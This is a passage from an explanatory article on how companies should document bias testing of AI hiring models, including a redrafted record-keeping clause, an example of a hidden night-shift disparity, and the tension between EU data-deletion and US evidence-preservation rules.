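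Secrecy also makes repairs harder, so privileged analysis is a poor way to control a model's quality, though it is useful for assessing legal exposure. Workday could protect its tests because it restricted them to people who needed them for legal advice, but the engineers who carry out clause 3 need to know which groups the model disadvantages and by how much. The more a company uses a test to run its product, the weaker its claim that the test was legal advice.

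### A better clause 5

Counsel could replace the clause with this:

> Engineers keep the results of every test under clauses 2 and 4, with the model version, the settings, the groups compared and the company's response. They write these records on the assumption that regulators and courts will read them. When counsel needs an analysis to advise on a specific legal question, counsel commissions it in writing, chooses the data and method, and limits access to people who need it for that advice. If the analysis points to a disparity that the engineering tests missed, engineers add the comparison to those tests. The company bases public statements only on engineering tests, includes the figures, dates, types of job, groups and exclusions in each statement, and corrects any statement it learns is misleading. It keeps Californian records for four years and EU technical documentation for ten. In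 the EU, it deletes individual ethnicity answers under clause 1 and keeps the totals. Counsel suspends routine deletion when a lawsuit is likely and decides which data the law still requires the company to delete.

The rule about adding comparisons deliberately gives up some protection. Suppose the engineering tests show a ratio of 0.85 overall, and counsel's analysis finds that the model shortlists 12 of every 100 men but only 6 of every 100 women for night-shift jobs. Engineers would then run the night-shift comparison themselves, and the ratio of 0.50 would enter a file that a claimant can probably obtain. Some defence lawyers would advise against this, but without the comparison the engineers can't fix the night-shift model, and the company would go on publishing 0.85 while its lawyers knew about the night-shift gap.

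The words "in the EU" matter in the retention rule because Article 4a's deletion rule conflicts with US law, under which a court may penalise a company that destroys evidence it should have kept. Keeping separate files for each region reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, since a claimant in California may ask for European test data on the same model. Aggregate results will often be enough to answer such a request, which is another reason to choose the breakdowns before the individual records are deleted.
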